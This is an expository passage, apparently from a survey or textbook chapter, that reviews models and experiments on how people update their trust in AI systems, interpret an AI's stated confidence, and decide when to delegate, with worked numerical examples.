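An AI with accuracy *q* gives a right answer with probability *q*, so Bayes' rule multiplies this distribution by *q* after a success and by 1 − *q* after an error. That amounts to adding 1 to *a* or to *b*. The two numbers therefore work like a tally of remembered successes and errors, even if the user has never seen the AI in action and is only guessing. Trust is the share of successes in the tally, *a*/(*a* + *b*). The size of the tally, *n*<sub>0</sub> = *a* + *b*, is the *prior strength*. If the user starts with trust *m*<sub>0</sub> and then sees *s* successes in *t* trials,

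$$\text{trust}=\frac{n_0m_0+s}{n_0+t}$$

A prior worth 10 observations with a mean of 60% is a tally of 6 successes and 4 errors. One more error makes it 6 out of 11, or 54.5%, and one more success makes it 7 out of 11, or 63.6%. Prior strength determines how fast trust moves:

| Prior strength (mean 60%) | After one error | After one success | After 8 right out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 observations | 40.0% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
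| 10 observations | 54.5% | 63.6% | 70.0% |
| 50 observations | 58.8% | 60.8% | 63.3% |

In every row, an error moves trust further than a success does, because the user expected a success. The difference grows with trust. At 90% trust, with a prior worth 10 observations, an error lowers trust by 8.2 points and a success raises it by only 0.9. This follows from Bayes' rule, though it can look like an overreaction to errors.

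### Learning a fixed fraction of each surprise

Psychologists often use a simpler model, the delta rule, in which trust moves by a fixed fraction *η* of each surprise:

$$\text{new trust}=\text{old trust}+\eta\,(\text{outcome}-\text{old trust})$$

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. With *η* = 0.1, a user who estimates the AI's reliability at 60% lowers that estimate to 54% after an error or raises it to 64% after a success. The prior worth 10 observations gives almost the same results.

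The two models diverge as results accumulate. The Beta-Binomial user's estimate also moves by a fraction of each surprise, but the fraction shrinks as the tally grows, from 1/11 for the first result to 1/50 for the fortieth. The delta rule's fraction stays at 1/10, so each new result reduces the weight of all earlier ones by a tenth. If the AI makes five errors and then gets five answers right, the Beta-Binomial user's estimate falls from 60% to 55%, as it would if the same results came in any other order. The delta-rule user's estimate ends at 62%, or at 45% if the errors come last.

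Giving recent results more weight makes sense if the AI's accuracy may change, for example because the provider replaces the model, but it wastes information if the accuracy is constant.

### An experiment with three tasks

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* reports the experiment that Biswas and colleagues later reanalysed. In it, 240 adults in the US worked with a single AI assistant on three tasks. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers so that it was right 30% of the time at spotting grammatical errors, 60% at planning a day's travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Each participant did ten trials of each task, for a total of 7,200, and the order of the tasks varied between participants.

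On each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. Whichever they chose, they then saw both the AI's answer and the correct one, so every trial gave them evidence about the AI's reliability. Finally, they estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

The researchers worked out each participant's prior strength from hypothetical questions. Before each task, participants gave their belief in the AI, then what that belief would be if the AI's next answer were correct and if it were incorrect. In the Beta-Binomial model, the gap between the two hypothetical beliefs is 1/(*n*<sub>0</sub> + 1). A gap of 9.1 percentage points therefore implies a prior worth 10 observations, and a gap of 20 points implies a prior worth 4.

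The researchers used these priors to calculate how far each result should have shifted each participant's beliefs. Participants' beliefs shifted in the right direction but at about half the Bayesian rate, with a slope of 0.52 (standard error 0.06). Psychologists call this *conservatism*, which Ward Edwards described in the 1960s.

### Half of what?

Conservatism is hard to tell apart from a strong prior. If a user gives each result only a fraction *λ* of its proper weight, the Beta-Binomial formula becomes

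$$\frac{n_0m_0+\lambda s}{n_0+\lambda t}=\frac{(n_0/\lambda)\,m_0+s}{(n_0/\lambda)+t}$$

Someone with a prior worth 10 observations who gives results half their weight behaves exactly like a perfect Bayesian with a prior worth 20. Only their answers to the hypothetical questions distinguish the two in this experiment. In effect, people in the experiment updated about half as much as their own answers implied they would. They may have been slow to learn, or may have overestimated how much a single result would sway them.

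Many of the hypothetical answers were also unusable, for instance because they implied that an error would raise trust. The slope of 0.52 comes from the 3,430 updates that passed the strictest checks, fewer than half of the total. Looser checks gave slopes of 0.47 to 0.49, and it hardly mattered whether the researchers replaced unusable answers with a prior worth 5, 10 or 20 observations. But they used these replacements in only about a third of the blocks they analysed. In the rest, the benchmark still depended on participants' answers, and random error in them would tend to push the slope below 1.

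The reanalysis allows a rough check that doesn't rely on the hypothetical questions. Participants who changed their reports at least once started each task with a belief that was on average 30.5 percentage points away from the AI's actual accuracy. After ten trials, they were still 21.1 points away, or about 69% of the initial error. A Beta-Binomial user keeps *n*<sub>0</sub>/(*n*<sub>0</sub> + 10) of the initial error, which is 69% when the prior is worth about 22 observations. People who have used chatbots for years might reasonably start with a prior that strong, but their experience was with other systems, and their initial beliefs were still about 30 points off on average.

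The average also combines two very different kinds of response. Two thirds of reports didn't change after a result, which pulls the average down. Among the rest, the slope was 0.949, close to the Bayesian rate. Few people therefore moved by half the Bayesian amount each time. The 0.949 slope doesn't show that these participants were good Bayesians, though, because selecting the reports that changed favours larger changes.

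Biswas and colleagues compared 13 models of how a participant's reports might develop over the ten trials of a task. The model that fitted best was

- no change at all, in 35.5% of cases,
- a delta rule with separate rates for good and bad news, in 26.1%,
- the basic delta rule, in 4.3%,
- the Beta-Binomial model, in 0.9%.

The researchers had to take the Beta-Binomial model's prior strengths from the hypothetical questions, but they could use whatever rates fitted best for the delta rules. Ten trials are also too few to identify a person's learning rule with much confidence. When the researchers simulated people who followed the two-rate delta rule, they identified that rule correctly only 40% of the time.

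### Taking trust from one task to the next

Participants carried their beliefs over from one task to the next. A belief 10 points higher at the end of one task was associated with a belief 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next, depending on the statistical model. The researchers consider this irrational because they regard the tasks as unrelated.

But the same AI performed these tasks, and if systems that are good at grammar also tend to be good at planning travel, a rational user should carry some trust over. In the simplest case, where accuracy varies equally across systems on both tasks and the user has learned the first accuracy exactly, the share to carry over is the correlation between the two accuracies, so a carry-over of 0.3 would be right if the correlation were 0.3. In this experiment, carrying trust over was misleading because an AI that had been 90% accurate on one task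 was only 30% or 60% accurate on the next, though participants had no reason to expect that drop.

It is also unclear how much trust participants carried over from one task to the next. Some people are more optimistic about AI in general. Each extra point on a five-point scale of general willingness to trust automation was associated with a starting belief 8.4 points higher. Such people would report high beliefs at the end of one task and the start of the next even if they learned nothing in between. When the researchers compared each participant only with themselves, the estimated carry-over fell to 0.04 and was not statistically significant. This estimate is probably too low, because the comparison uses only two transitions per person and an unusually high belief at the start of the second task also tends to raise the belief at the end of it.

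The order of the tasks provides cleaner evidence, because it didn't depend on how optimistic a participant was. Each extra percentage point of actual accuracy in the previous task raised the next starting belief by 0.088 points. Having just seen the AI at 90% rather than 30% therefore had a real but modest effect, raising the starting belief by about 5 points.

### From belief to delegation

Participants were more likely to let the AI answer when their belief in it was higher and when their self-confidence was lower. In a logistic model with both predictors measured from 0 to 1, the coefficient was 1.92 for belief and −1.54 for self-confidence. An increase of 0.1 therefore multiplied the odds of delegating by 1.21 for belief and by 0.86 for self-confidence.

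The researchers conclude that belief mattered more. But the standard errors are above 0.3, so the two effects could easily be the same size, as they would be if people simply compared their trust with their self-confidence. Neither effect is strong, so these participants were far from following a strict threshold. For someone equally likely to delegate or not, 20 more points of belief would raise the chance of delegating only from 50% to about 59%.

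### Algorithm aversion

Conservatism seems to contradict a well-known finding. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term *algorithm aversion* for people's tendency to avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. As *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* summarises their work, a few visible errors can reduce trust more than Bayes' rule would, and people then rely less even on algorithms that outperform the alternative.

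Part of the explanation may be that an experiment can measure either belief or choice. Suppose a user is right 70% of the time but believes they are right 78% of the time, and begins with 80% trust in the AI and a prior worth 10 observations. If the user is Bayesian, one error lowers their trust to 72.7%, which is below 78%, so they stop following the AI. If they learn at half the Bayesian rate, their trust falls only to 76.4%, but they still stop. An experimenter who recorded only the choice would see the user abandon a better AI after a single mistake. The user's problem is overconfidence in their own answers, and they may even be slow to learn about the AI.

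The size of the drop also depends on the user's starting expectations. A user who begins at 95%, with the same prior strength, loses 8.6 points after an error, while one who begins at 50% loses 4.5. The drop can be larger still if the user's prior isn't a smooth Beta distribution. Suppose a user thinks a program is equally likely to be perfect or to be right only 60% of the time. Their trust starts at 80%, and a single error reduces it to 60%, because a perfect program would not have made one. Many people may think of calculators and satnavs this way. An experimenter would need to know their whole prior, not just its mean, to show that they overreact to errors.

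Whether aversion to an AI lasts can also depend on the task. Participants in the three-task experiment kept seeing the AI's results whatever they chose. But someone who stops using an AI at work may never see its later successes, so an unlucky start can make them avoid it permanently.

People in the three tasks may have reacted more strongly to errors than to successes. For a surprise of the same size, the odds that they changed their report were about 12% lower after a success than after an error. Biswas and colleagues caution that this could also be due to coarse reporting, or to people near the top of the scale having no room to go up. The experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so it cannot show whether people are harsher on machines than on other people.

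### Easy mistakes and hard successes

People don't treat all errors alike, as a tally does. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, begin with how we judge other people. We assume that people vary in ability, questions vary in difficulty, and more able people do better on every question. A mistake on an easy question is then strong evidence of low ability, and a success on a hard question is strong evidence of high ability.

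Suppose an AI is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong one gets 98% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, and a weak one gets 80% and 20%. (These numbers are invented.)

| The user sees the AI | Likelihood ratio, strong to weak | Probability that it is strong |
|---|---|---|
| fail an easy question | 2/20 = 0.1 | 9% |
| fail a hard question | 40/80 = 0.5 | 33% |
| pass an easy question | 98/80 ≈ 1.2 | 55% |
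| pass a hard question | 60/20 = 3 | 75% |

This reasoning is sound if the same questions are hard for the AI and for people. Dreyfuss and Raux call assuming this *human projection*. People also seem to expect an AI to make choices like theirs. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted the choices that OpenAI's GPT-4o would make on a person's behalf. On average, their predictions were closer to the choices people made than to GPT-4o's choices.

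To test projection, Dreyfuss and Raux used 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests, and measured the difficulty of each by the percentage of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82% right, and its success was unrelated to how hard the problems were for people. But the 911 people who predicted its results gave it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest.

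Participants then saw ChatGPT pass or fail one problem and revised their prediction for another. A success raised their predictions by 0.16 points more for each additional point of difficulty, and a failure lowered them by 0.08 points less. Across the experiment's range of difficulty, a success on a hard problem raised predictions about 13 points more than a success on an easy one, and a failure on an easy problem lowered them about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one.

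These inferences were wrong for this AI, but participants couldn't have known that its performance was unrelated to what humans find difficult. Dreyfuss and Raux see projection more as something people fall back on when they know little about a system than as a simple bias.

They found something similar outside the laboratory when they showed 905 current or expecting parents real mistakes made by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Asked which car seat to buy, for example, a chatbot might explain where in the car to install one, or it might recommend a brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily have made the first mistake. Separate raters had judged the answers in each pair equally useless. Parents who saw the stranger mistakes lowered their belief in Dewey's performance by 80% more than parents who saw the more reasonable ones. Afterwards, 39% of the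 parents who saw the stranger mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over one to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group.

Projection could therefore help explain why some studies find aversion to algorithms and others find the opposite. An AI that fails at something easy loses more trust than it would if people only counted its successes and failures, and one that succeeds at something hard gains more.

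### One tally or several?

A user who keeps a single tally of an AI's results learns quickly but can't discover that it is good at some things and bad at others. Dreyfuss and Raux show that full projection has the same effect. If the AI beats people on one kind of task, the user concludes that it has higher ability and must beat them on the other kind too. In their model, such a user eventually adopts the AI for everything or for nothing. Non-adoption can always persist, because a user who never delegates sees no results that might change their mind.

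They tested this with two sets of mathematics problems. People got 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set right, while the AI got 66% of each, so the best choice was a person for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. Participants chose 60 times whether to delegate a problem to a person or the AI, and each time saw only the result of the one they chose. They then picked a person or the AI for ten more problems of each kind.

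For 59 participants, the AI was "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. For another 58, it was a "black box". In the Morgan group, 34% chose the AI for everything and 55% made the best choice, compared with 15% and 73% in the black-box group. Participants in an earlier, larger sample also chose the AI for everything less often when it was a black box, but they were no more likely to make the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think many participants in the earlier sample had misjudged how hard the problems were for people, so they labelled the two sets "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample. Choosing the AI for everything was a mild mistake. It would get 13.2 of the 20 problems right on average, compared with 14.4 for the best choice and 10.1 for choosing people for everything.

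Most people probably keep something between a single tally of an AI's right and wrong answers and a separate tally for every kind of question. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law to logic puzzles. Participants predicted whether an AI would answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise their prediction. They left it unchanged for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so the researchers had to train a language model to find pairs that would change people's minds.

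Under that model, people would revise their prediction an estimated 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. This again resembles an overreaction to errors, but a Bayesian who expected the AI to do well would also learn more from its failures.

Users can get worse results from a more capable AI if they generalise badly from what they have seen it do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one AI that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second AI do multivariable calculus may trust it with all of mathematics, and so get more wrong answers than with the first.

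They looked for this effect in eight language models from 2023 by comparing the models' answers with the beliefs people would probably form about the models. GPT-4 matched those beliefs best for a user willing to rely on an AI with a 50% chance of being right. For a user who demanded 99%, it matched them worst, because people were too confident about questions it got wrong. However, at the 99% threshold all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392, and each score came from only 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the ranking may be partly due to chance.

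## Reading the AI's stated confidence

A plain tally of right and wrong answers counts a wrong answer given at 95% confidence the same as one given at 55%. Many AI systems state a confidence with each answer, and a user who can interpret it doesn't have to trust every answer equally. But many are overconfident, and usually nobody tells users how far to trust the numbers, so they have to learn for themselves what a particular AI's "90%" means.

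### A straight line on the log odds scale

Li and Steyvers, in the dot experiment where people could learn only about the AI, describe this reading with two numbers. If *c* is the stated confidence and *v* is the user's belief that this answer is right, then

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v}=b+w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The intercept *b* is baseline trust, the user's log odds that the AI is right when it states 50% confidence. The slope *w* is the user's sensitivity to the stated confidence. A user with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes the stated confidence at face value, and one with *w* = 0 ignores it. If *w* is negative, the user trusts the AI less the more confident it says it is.

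The average participant began with an intercept of 0.60 and a slope of 0.69. That person reads a stated 50% as 65%, and a stated 90% as 89%. The participant's reading is higher than the AI's stated confidence below about 87%, and slightly lower above it.

### Learning two numbers at once

After each result, the model applies the delta rule to both numbers, with a learning rate *α* for each. The surprise is again the outcome minus the user's belief, here *v*:

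$$\text{new }b=b+\alpha_b\,(\text{outcome}-v)$$

$$\text{new }w=w+\alpha_w\,(\text{outcome}-v)\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The last factor makes the change in slope depend on the AI's stated confidence. An answer given with 50% confidence has log odds of zero, so its outcome can't change the slope. An error at 90% confidence lowers the slope, while an error at 10% raises it because the low confidence was justified.

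If the average participant sees the AI make an error at 90% stated confidence, the surprise is −0.89. With learning rates of 0.46 for the intercept and 0.05 for the slope, the intercept falls to 0.19 and the slope to 0.59.

| Stated confidence | Read as, before the error | Read as, after the error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29% | 25% |
| 50% | 65% | 55% |
| 70% | 77% | 67% |
| 90% | 89% | 82% |

One confident error has lowered the user's trust at every level of confidence, including levels at which the AI hasn't been tested.

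### Four AIs, fifty trials

Li and Steyvers assigned each of 200 people to one of four AIs and paid them a cent each time they correctly judged whether the AI was right. All four AIs were right half the time, so that a participant who always said "correct" would score only 50%, but they differed in the confidence they stated. The standard AI typically stated 73% when it was right and 27% when it was wrong. The overconfident AI typically stated 88% when right and 50% when wrong, and the underconfident AI 50% and 12%. The reversed AI stated 27% when right and 73% when wrong.

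On the log odds scale, the confidence of each AI followed one bell curve for right answers and another, equally wide, for wrong ones. In that case the true relationship between confidence and accuracy is itself a straight line:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{right}\mid c)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid c)}=\log\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}+\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma^2}\left(\log\frac{c}{1-c}-\frac{\mu_1+\mu_0}{2}\right)$$

Here *θ* is the AI's accuracy, *μ*<sub>1</sub> and *μ*<sub>0</sub> are the centres of the two curves, and *σ* is their width. With the published settings, the slope is 8 for the first three AIs and −8 for the reversed one. The cut-off in the table is the stated confidence at which the AI is as likely to be right as wrong. The learned cut-off is a rough estimate from the average intercept and slope on the last trial.

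| AI | Accuracy of judgments, first 10 trials | Last 10 trials | True cut-off | Learned cut-off | Learned slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% | 50% | 48% | about 2.8 |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% | 73% | 66% | about 2.8 |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% | 27% | 29% | about 2.8 |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% | 50% | 59% | −1.2 |

With the first three AIs, people nearly found the right cut-off, and most of their remaining errors came from a slope that was too shallow. A perfect judge would have been right 97% of the time.

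The shallow slope may not reflect their beliefs, though. The model assumes that someone who thinks the AI has a 70% chance of being right says "correct" 70% of the time, but someone trying to earn as much as possible would say it every time. The fitted slope depends on both what people believed and how consistently they acted on it, which is again the problem of separating belief from choice.

The model's predictions matched 75% of choices, compared with 50% for guessing. The model also reproduced the rise in accuracy for each AI. Li and Steyvers fitted six parameters to each person's 50 choices and reported no comparison with another learning rule. The result therefore shows that this kind of learning can explain the data, but not whether another kind would explain them better.

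Li and Steyvers also found that learning rates differed by outcome. With the overconfident AI, people adjusted baseline trust more after errors (0.46) than after right answers (0.29), and adjusted the slope far more after right answers (0.55) than after errors (0.05). They conclude that people learn most from the most informative mistakes, such as those of a highly confident AI, but such mistakes hardly ever happened with these settings. The overconfident AI's wrong answers came at around 50% confidence, and fewer than one in 3,000 would have appeared on the screen as 90%. At 50% confidence, the slope barely moves whatever the learning rate, so the data provide little evidence about the 0.05 rate. The error at 90% confidence in the worked example is also an extrapolation.

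### The reversed scale

With the reversed AI, 44% of participants failed to learn, compared with fewer than 15% with each of the other AIs. Li and Steyvers counted people as learners if they judged the AI correctly on more than 60% of the last 20 trials. This test is rough, because someone guessing would pass it about 13% of the time.

The average learner ended with a slope of −2.15 and the average non-learner with one of 0.01. The non-learners had apparently stopped using the AI's stated confidence, rather than continuing to treat high confidence as a good sign. Ignoring it may be a reasonable step towards discovering that higher confidence meant the AI was less likely to be right. Non-learners also adjusted their slopes much more slowly. After an error by the AI, their rate was 0.015, compared with 0.50 for learners.

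Conditions otherwise favoured learning. Participants got immediate feedback and had no evidence of their own to weigh against the AI's. The AI was right 50% of the time, so they had as many errors as successes to learn from, whereas a user whose AI is right 95% of the time sees an error only once in 20 cases. The AI's confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones unrealistically well, with an AUROC of about 0.998. Yona and colleagues found values of 0.70 to 0.85 in most published work on language models. With a real AI, people would learn less from each result about what the confidence means.

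### When the numbers are wrong

Researchers who ran early experiments on confidence displays mostly assumed that the AI's stated confidence was well calibrated. In 2020, Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found that people were more willing to trust an AI when its stated confidence was above 80% and more sceptical when it was below 60%. That is a sensible response if the AI is well calibrated, and later researchers studied what happens when it isn't.

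Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants answered first, saw the AI's answer and confidence, then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Participants practised on ten photographs without learning the correct answers, then did 30 more. A second experiment repeated this with another 126 people, who were told during practice whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and were shown the correct answer after each practice photograph.

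| Average stated confidence | Advice adopted, no help | Gain in accuracy | Advice adopted, with help | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points | 45% | 7.0 points |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 points | 59% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points | 46% | 8.0 points |

Without help, only 29% of people with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one noticed the problem. This is understandable because even someone who knew the correct answers would need about 80 results to distinguish a ten-point gap between confidence and accuracy from chance.

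With help, about three quarters recognised the miscalibration, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Someone who knows that an AI overstates its confidence by ten points should treat its 80% like a calibrated AI's 70%, and so adopt its advice about 59% of the time. People adopted it only 46% of the time. Those with the underconfident AI should have increased their adoption rate to 59%, but they hardly changed it. Both groups trusted the AI's predictions less than the well-calibrated group did, though the AI was equally accurate. People seem to have taken any miscalibration as a reason to distrust the AI, when they only needed to adjust how they read its stated confidence.

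The instructions may explain part of this. Their example of overconfidence was an AI that states 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. A participant who subtracted the same 20 points would read a stated 80% as 60%, below the 65% accuracy that people achieved alone. But the matching example for the underconfident AI should have made people follow that AI more, and it did not.

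In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles with a simulated AI that was right on ten and described its confidence as high, medium or low. The researchers called the AI's answer calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the AI's answer was calibrated and by 2 when it was miscalibrated. People often kept their own wrong answer when the AI was right but sounded unsure.

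Calibration usually describes a set of answers, not a single one, and Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that what they varied is closer to discrimination. The AI's high and low confidence labels correctly indicated whether its answer was right on eight puzzles and were misleading on seven. Overall, the labels were nearly useless, and a user who knew this would have ignored them. The result shows that people strongly follow such labels by default. The size of the effect is less certain, because everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, and the puzzles with misleading labels may have been harder.

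### Confident errors

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) showed people a question-answering system's answer and its confidence, then asked them to bet on whether the answer was right. A few confident errors damaged people's trust and reduced their winnings, and neither recovered easily once the confidence became reliable again. People were more forgiving when the system was right but had sounded unsure, although the two kinds of miscalibration cost them the same.

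The log odds model offers a simple reason for this difference. A user with the average starting values reads 90% as 89% and 10% as 29%, so an error at 90% produces a surprise of 0.89, while a success at 10% produces a surprise of 0.71. Both lower the slope because the stated confidence was misleading, but the error also lowers baseline trust, while the success raises it. Some seemingly unforgiving behaviour could be ordinary learning by people who expected the AI to be fairly good. The slow recovery needs another explanation, such as learning rates that fall after a bad experience.

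Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) found in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* that making an AI look more confident than it is can improve people's final answers, even if the AI was well calibrated to begin with. The prospect-theory correction of Nizri and colleagues uses the same idea. If people's slope is below 1, spreading the displayed numbers further apart can compensate. The right adjustment also depends on the intercept. For the average starting values in the dot experiment, a designer should display 91% for people to read 90%, but 59% for them to read 70%. Users who see results will adjust their reading, so the designer would have to keep changing the display.

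### Why calibration is not enough

In principle, users can correct for a consistent miscalibration, as most participants in the dot experiment learned to do. Designers can also correct it by rescaling the numbers, but rescaling cannot fix poor discrimination.

In their 2025 paper, Li and Steyvers calculate what discrimination is worth to a user who knows exactly how the AI's confidence relates to its accuracy. They measure it by *d*, the distance between the two bell curves divided by their width, which determines the AUROC:

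$$d=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma},\qquad \text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The user follows the AI only above the switch-point. If the user is right with probability *p*<sub>self</sub> on every question, their final accuracy is

$$p_{self}\big[\theta\,\Phi(r)+(1-\theta)\,\Phi(r+d)\big]+\theta\big[1-\Phi(r)\big],\qquad r=\frac{\operatorname{logit}p_{self}-\operatorname{logit}\theta}{d}-\frac d2$$

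where logit means log odds. The first term covers the questions on which the user keeps their own answer, and the second those on which they follow the AI and it is right. The formula contains the AI's accuracy and its discrimination, but not its calibration, because this user has already corrected for that.

On questions with several possible answers, for example, a user who is right 70% of the time reaches 82% accuracy with an AI that is right 80% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71. The same user reaches 83% with an AI that is right only 75% of the time but has an AUROC of 0.85. The less accurate AI is then the better assistant, which Li and Steyvers call an inversion. This can't happen if the user is only guessing, because that user should always follow the AI.

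To test this, they showed 110 people moving dots in four colours and asked which colour was most common. Participants answered, saw an AI's answer and confidence, could change their answer, and then learned the correct one. Each participant did 100 trials with one of five AIs. The last column shows the formula's result for each group's average unaided accuracy.

| AI accuracy | AUROC | People alone | People with the AI | Formula |
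|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

The AI in the last row was no more accurate than the average participant, yet it helped people more than the first three AIs, all of which were right 66% of the time. With feedback on every trial, people came within a few points of the formula. They could have done better than it, because the formula treats their confidence as constant, while real users know that some of their answers are better than others.

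Inversions may be less common among real systems. Across 102 variants of older language models, accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.84 on a reading comprehension test, so the more accurate model usually had more informative confidence too. The formula also assumes that the user does as well on the questions where the AI is unsure as on the others. If the same questions are hard for both, the user's own answer is a less accurate fallback than the formula implies.

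### Confidence that fits the user's own

An AI's stated confidence can mislead the user even when it is calibrated and discriminates well, because both properties describe the AI by itself. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested their 2023 argument that the AI's confidence also has to fit the user's. In their work, "confidence" means the probability each party gives to the correct answer being yes.

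Suppose a physician and an AI assess 200 patients for a disease. The AI relies heavily on a blood test. The physician doubts the diagnosis when a patient takes a medicine that can inflate the test result, which the AI doesn't know. (The numbers are invented.)

| | AI states 60% | AI states 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Physician doubts it | 22 of 40 have the disease (55%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Physician suspects it | 38 of 60 (63%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
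| All patients | 60 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, but among the patients the physician doubts, those with the higher stated confidence are less likely to have the disease, because a very high test result is often due to the medicine. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the physician should diagnose the disease in these patients when the AI states 60% and reject it when the AI states 80%. A physician who trusts the AI more when it is more confident won't do this. With the best rule, the physician diagnoses 144 patients correctly, compared with 140 under the best rule that never treats higher confidence as a reason to reject the disease.

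*Human alignment* requires that whenever the user and the AI are both at least as confident of yes in one group of cases as in another, yes is at least as probable in the first group. If yes has a 40% probability in the first group and 55% in the second, the violation is 15 percentage points. The largest such violation is the maximum alignment error. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that this error limits the loss from using a rule in which trust rises with confidence.

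One remedy is *multicalibration*, which here means calibrating the AI separately for each level of the user's confidence. When the physician doubts that a patient has the disease, the display would show 55% or 40%, and for other patients it would show 63% or 90%. The physician can then diagnose the disease whenever the number is above 50%. The physician has to give an opinion before the system can show the right number.

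In the 2025 experiment, 703 people played a card game. The computer drew one card from a pile of 65, and participants guessed whether it was red or black after seeing 21 of the cards. They then saw the AI's confidence that it was red and could change their guess. The AI was calibrated by design. For each confidence it stated, one pile had a higher share of red cards and another had a share lower by the same amount. The researchers varied the alignment by choosing which cards participants saw. In the least aligned group, the visible cards moved people's estimates towards the AI's stated confidence, which hid where it was wrong.

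People in the two well-aligned groups corrected a first guess that wasn't the best one at least 15 percentage points more often than people in the least aligned group. But choosing different cards also gave people different information. Participants in the least aligned group disagreed with the AI less often, so the AI had fewer chances to correct them. The researchers calculated that the best results achievable under the theory hardly differed between groups, so the theoretical limit can't explain a gap this large.

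A fourth group allows a cleaner test. Its cards were chosen in the same way as the least aligned group's, but the researchers had multicalibrated the AI's confidence using data from 302 other players. This lowered the maximum alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12. People chose the best final guess about 2 percentage points more often, whether their first guess had been good or bad, though the evidence for an improvement after bad first guesses was weak. Alignment therefore seems to help, but the gain from realigning the AI's confidence in this game was small.

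It might also make learning faster. Without alignment, a user with four levels of confidence and an AI with ten has 40 combinations to learn about separately. With alignment, the user needs only one cut-off for each of their own four levels. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, measure the cost of learning by *regret*, the total payoff lost over *T* cases compared with someone who knew the best rule from the start. If the user has *H* levels of confidence and the AI has *B*, then

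$$\text{without alignment, regret is at least of order }\sqrt{H\,B\,T};\qquad\text{with it, at most of order }\sqrt{H\,T\log T}$$

Alignment replaces *B* with log *T*. The logarithm of 1,000 is about 7, so after 1,000 cases the advantage is modest for an AI with ten levels of confidence and larger for one that uses every percentage point. (The formulas leave out constants, so they are only a rough guide to actual losses.)

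The researchers then ran learning algorithms on recorded human data, including the card game and four tasks such as spotting sarcasm and dating paintings. Algorithms that looked for a cut-off lost less than one that learned each combination separately, except on a task about people's incomes, where the probability of yes often didn't rise with the AI's confidence. The other datasets weren't perfectly aligned either, but a cut-off works as long as the probability of yes rises with the AI's confidence at each level of the user's own. Only the algorithms learned in these tests, and they saw every outcome whatever they decided. A doctor who starts antibiotics before the laboratory result arrives will also see that result, but a bank that refuses a loan doesn't find out whether it would have been repaid.

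### Confidence in words

Chatbots often do not state their confidence as a number, so users have to infer it from phrases such as "I'm not certain" and from the explanation that comes with the answer. Using multiple-choice and short-answer questions, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) compared language models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models assign to possible answers, with how likely people thought the answers were to be right. People tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

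In the log odds model, a long explanation would act like a higher intercept, adding the same amount to the user's log odds whether the answer is right or wrong. If answers vary in length for reasons unrelated to their accuracy, length also makes it harder for the user to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers then reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, using uncertain language when that confidence was low. People's estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal confidence had contained useful information about their reliability that their usual wording did not convey. Better wording can convey only the information that the internal confidence contains, however, so an explanation will still mislead readers when the model has high internal confidence in a wrong answer.

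## When the correct answer is hidden or costly to check

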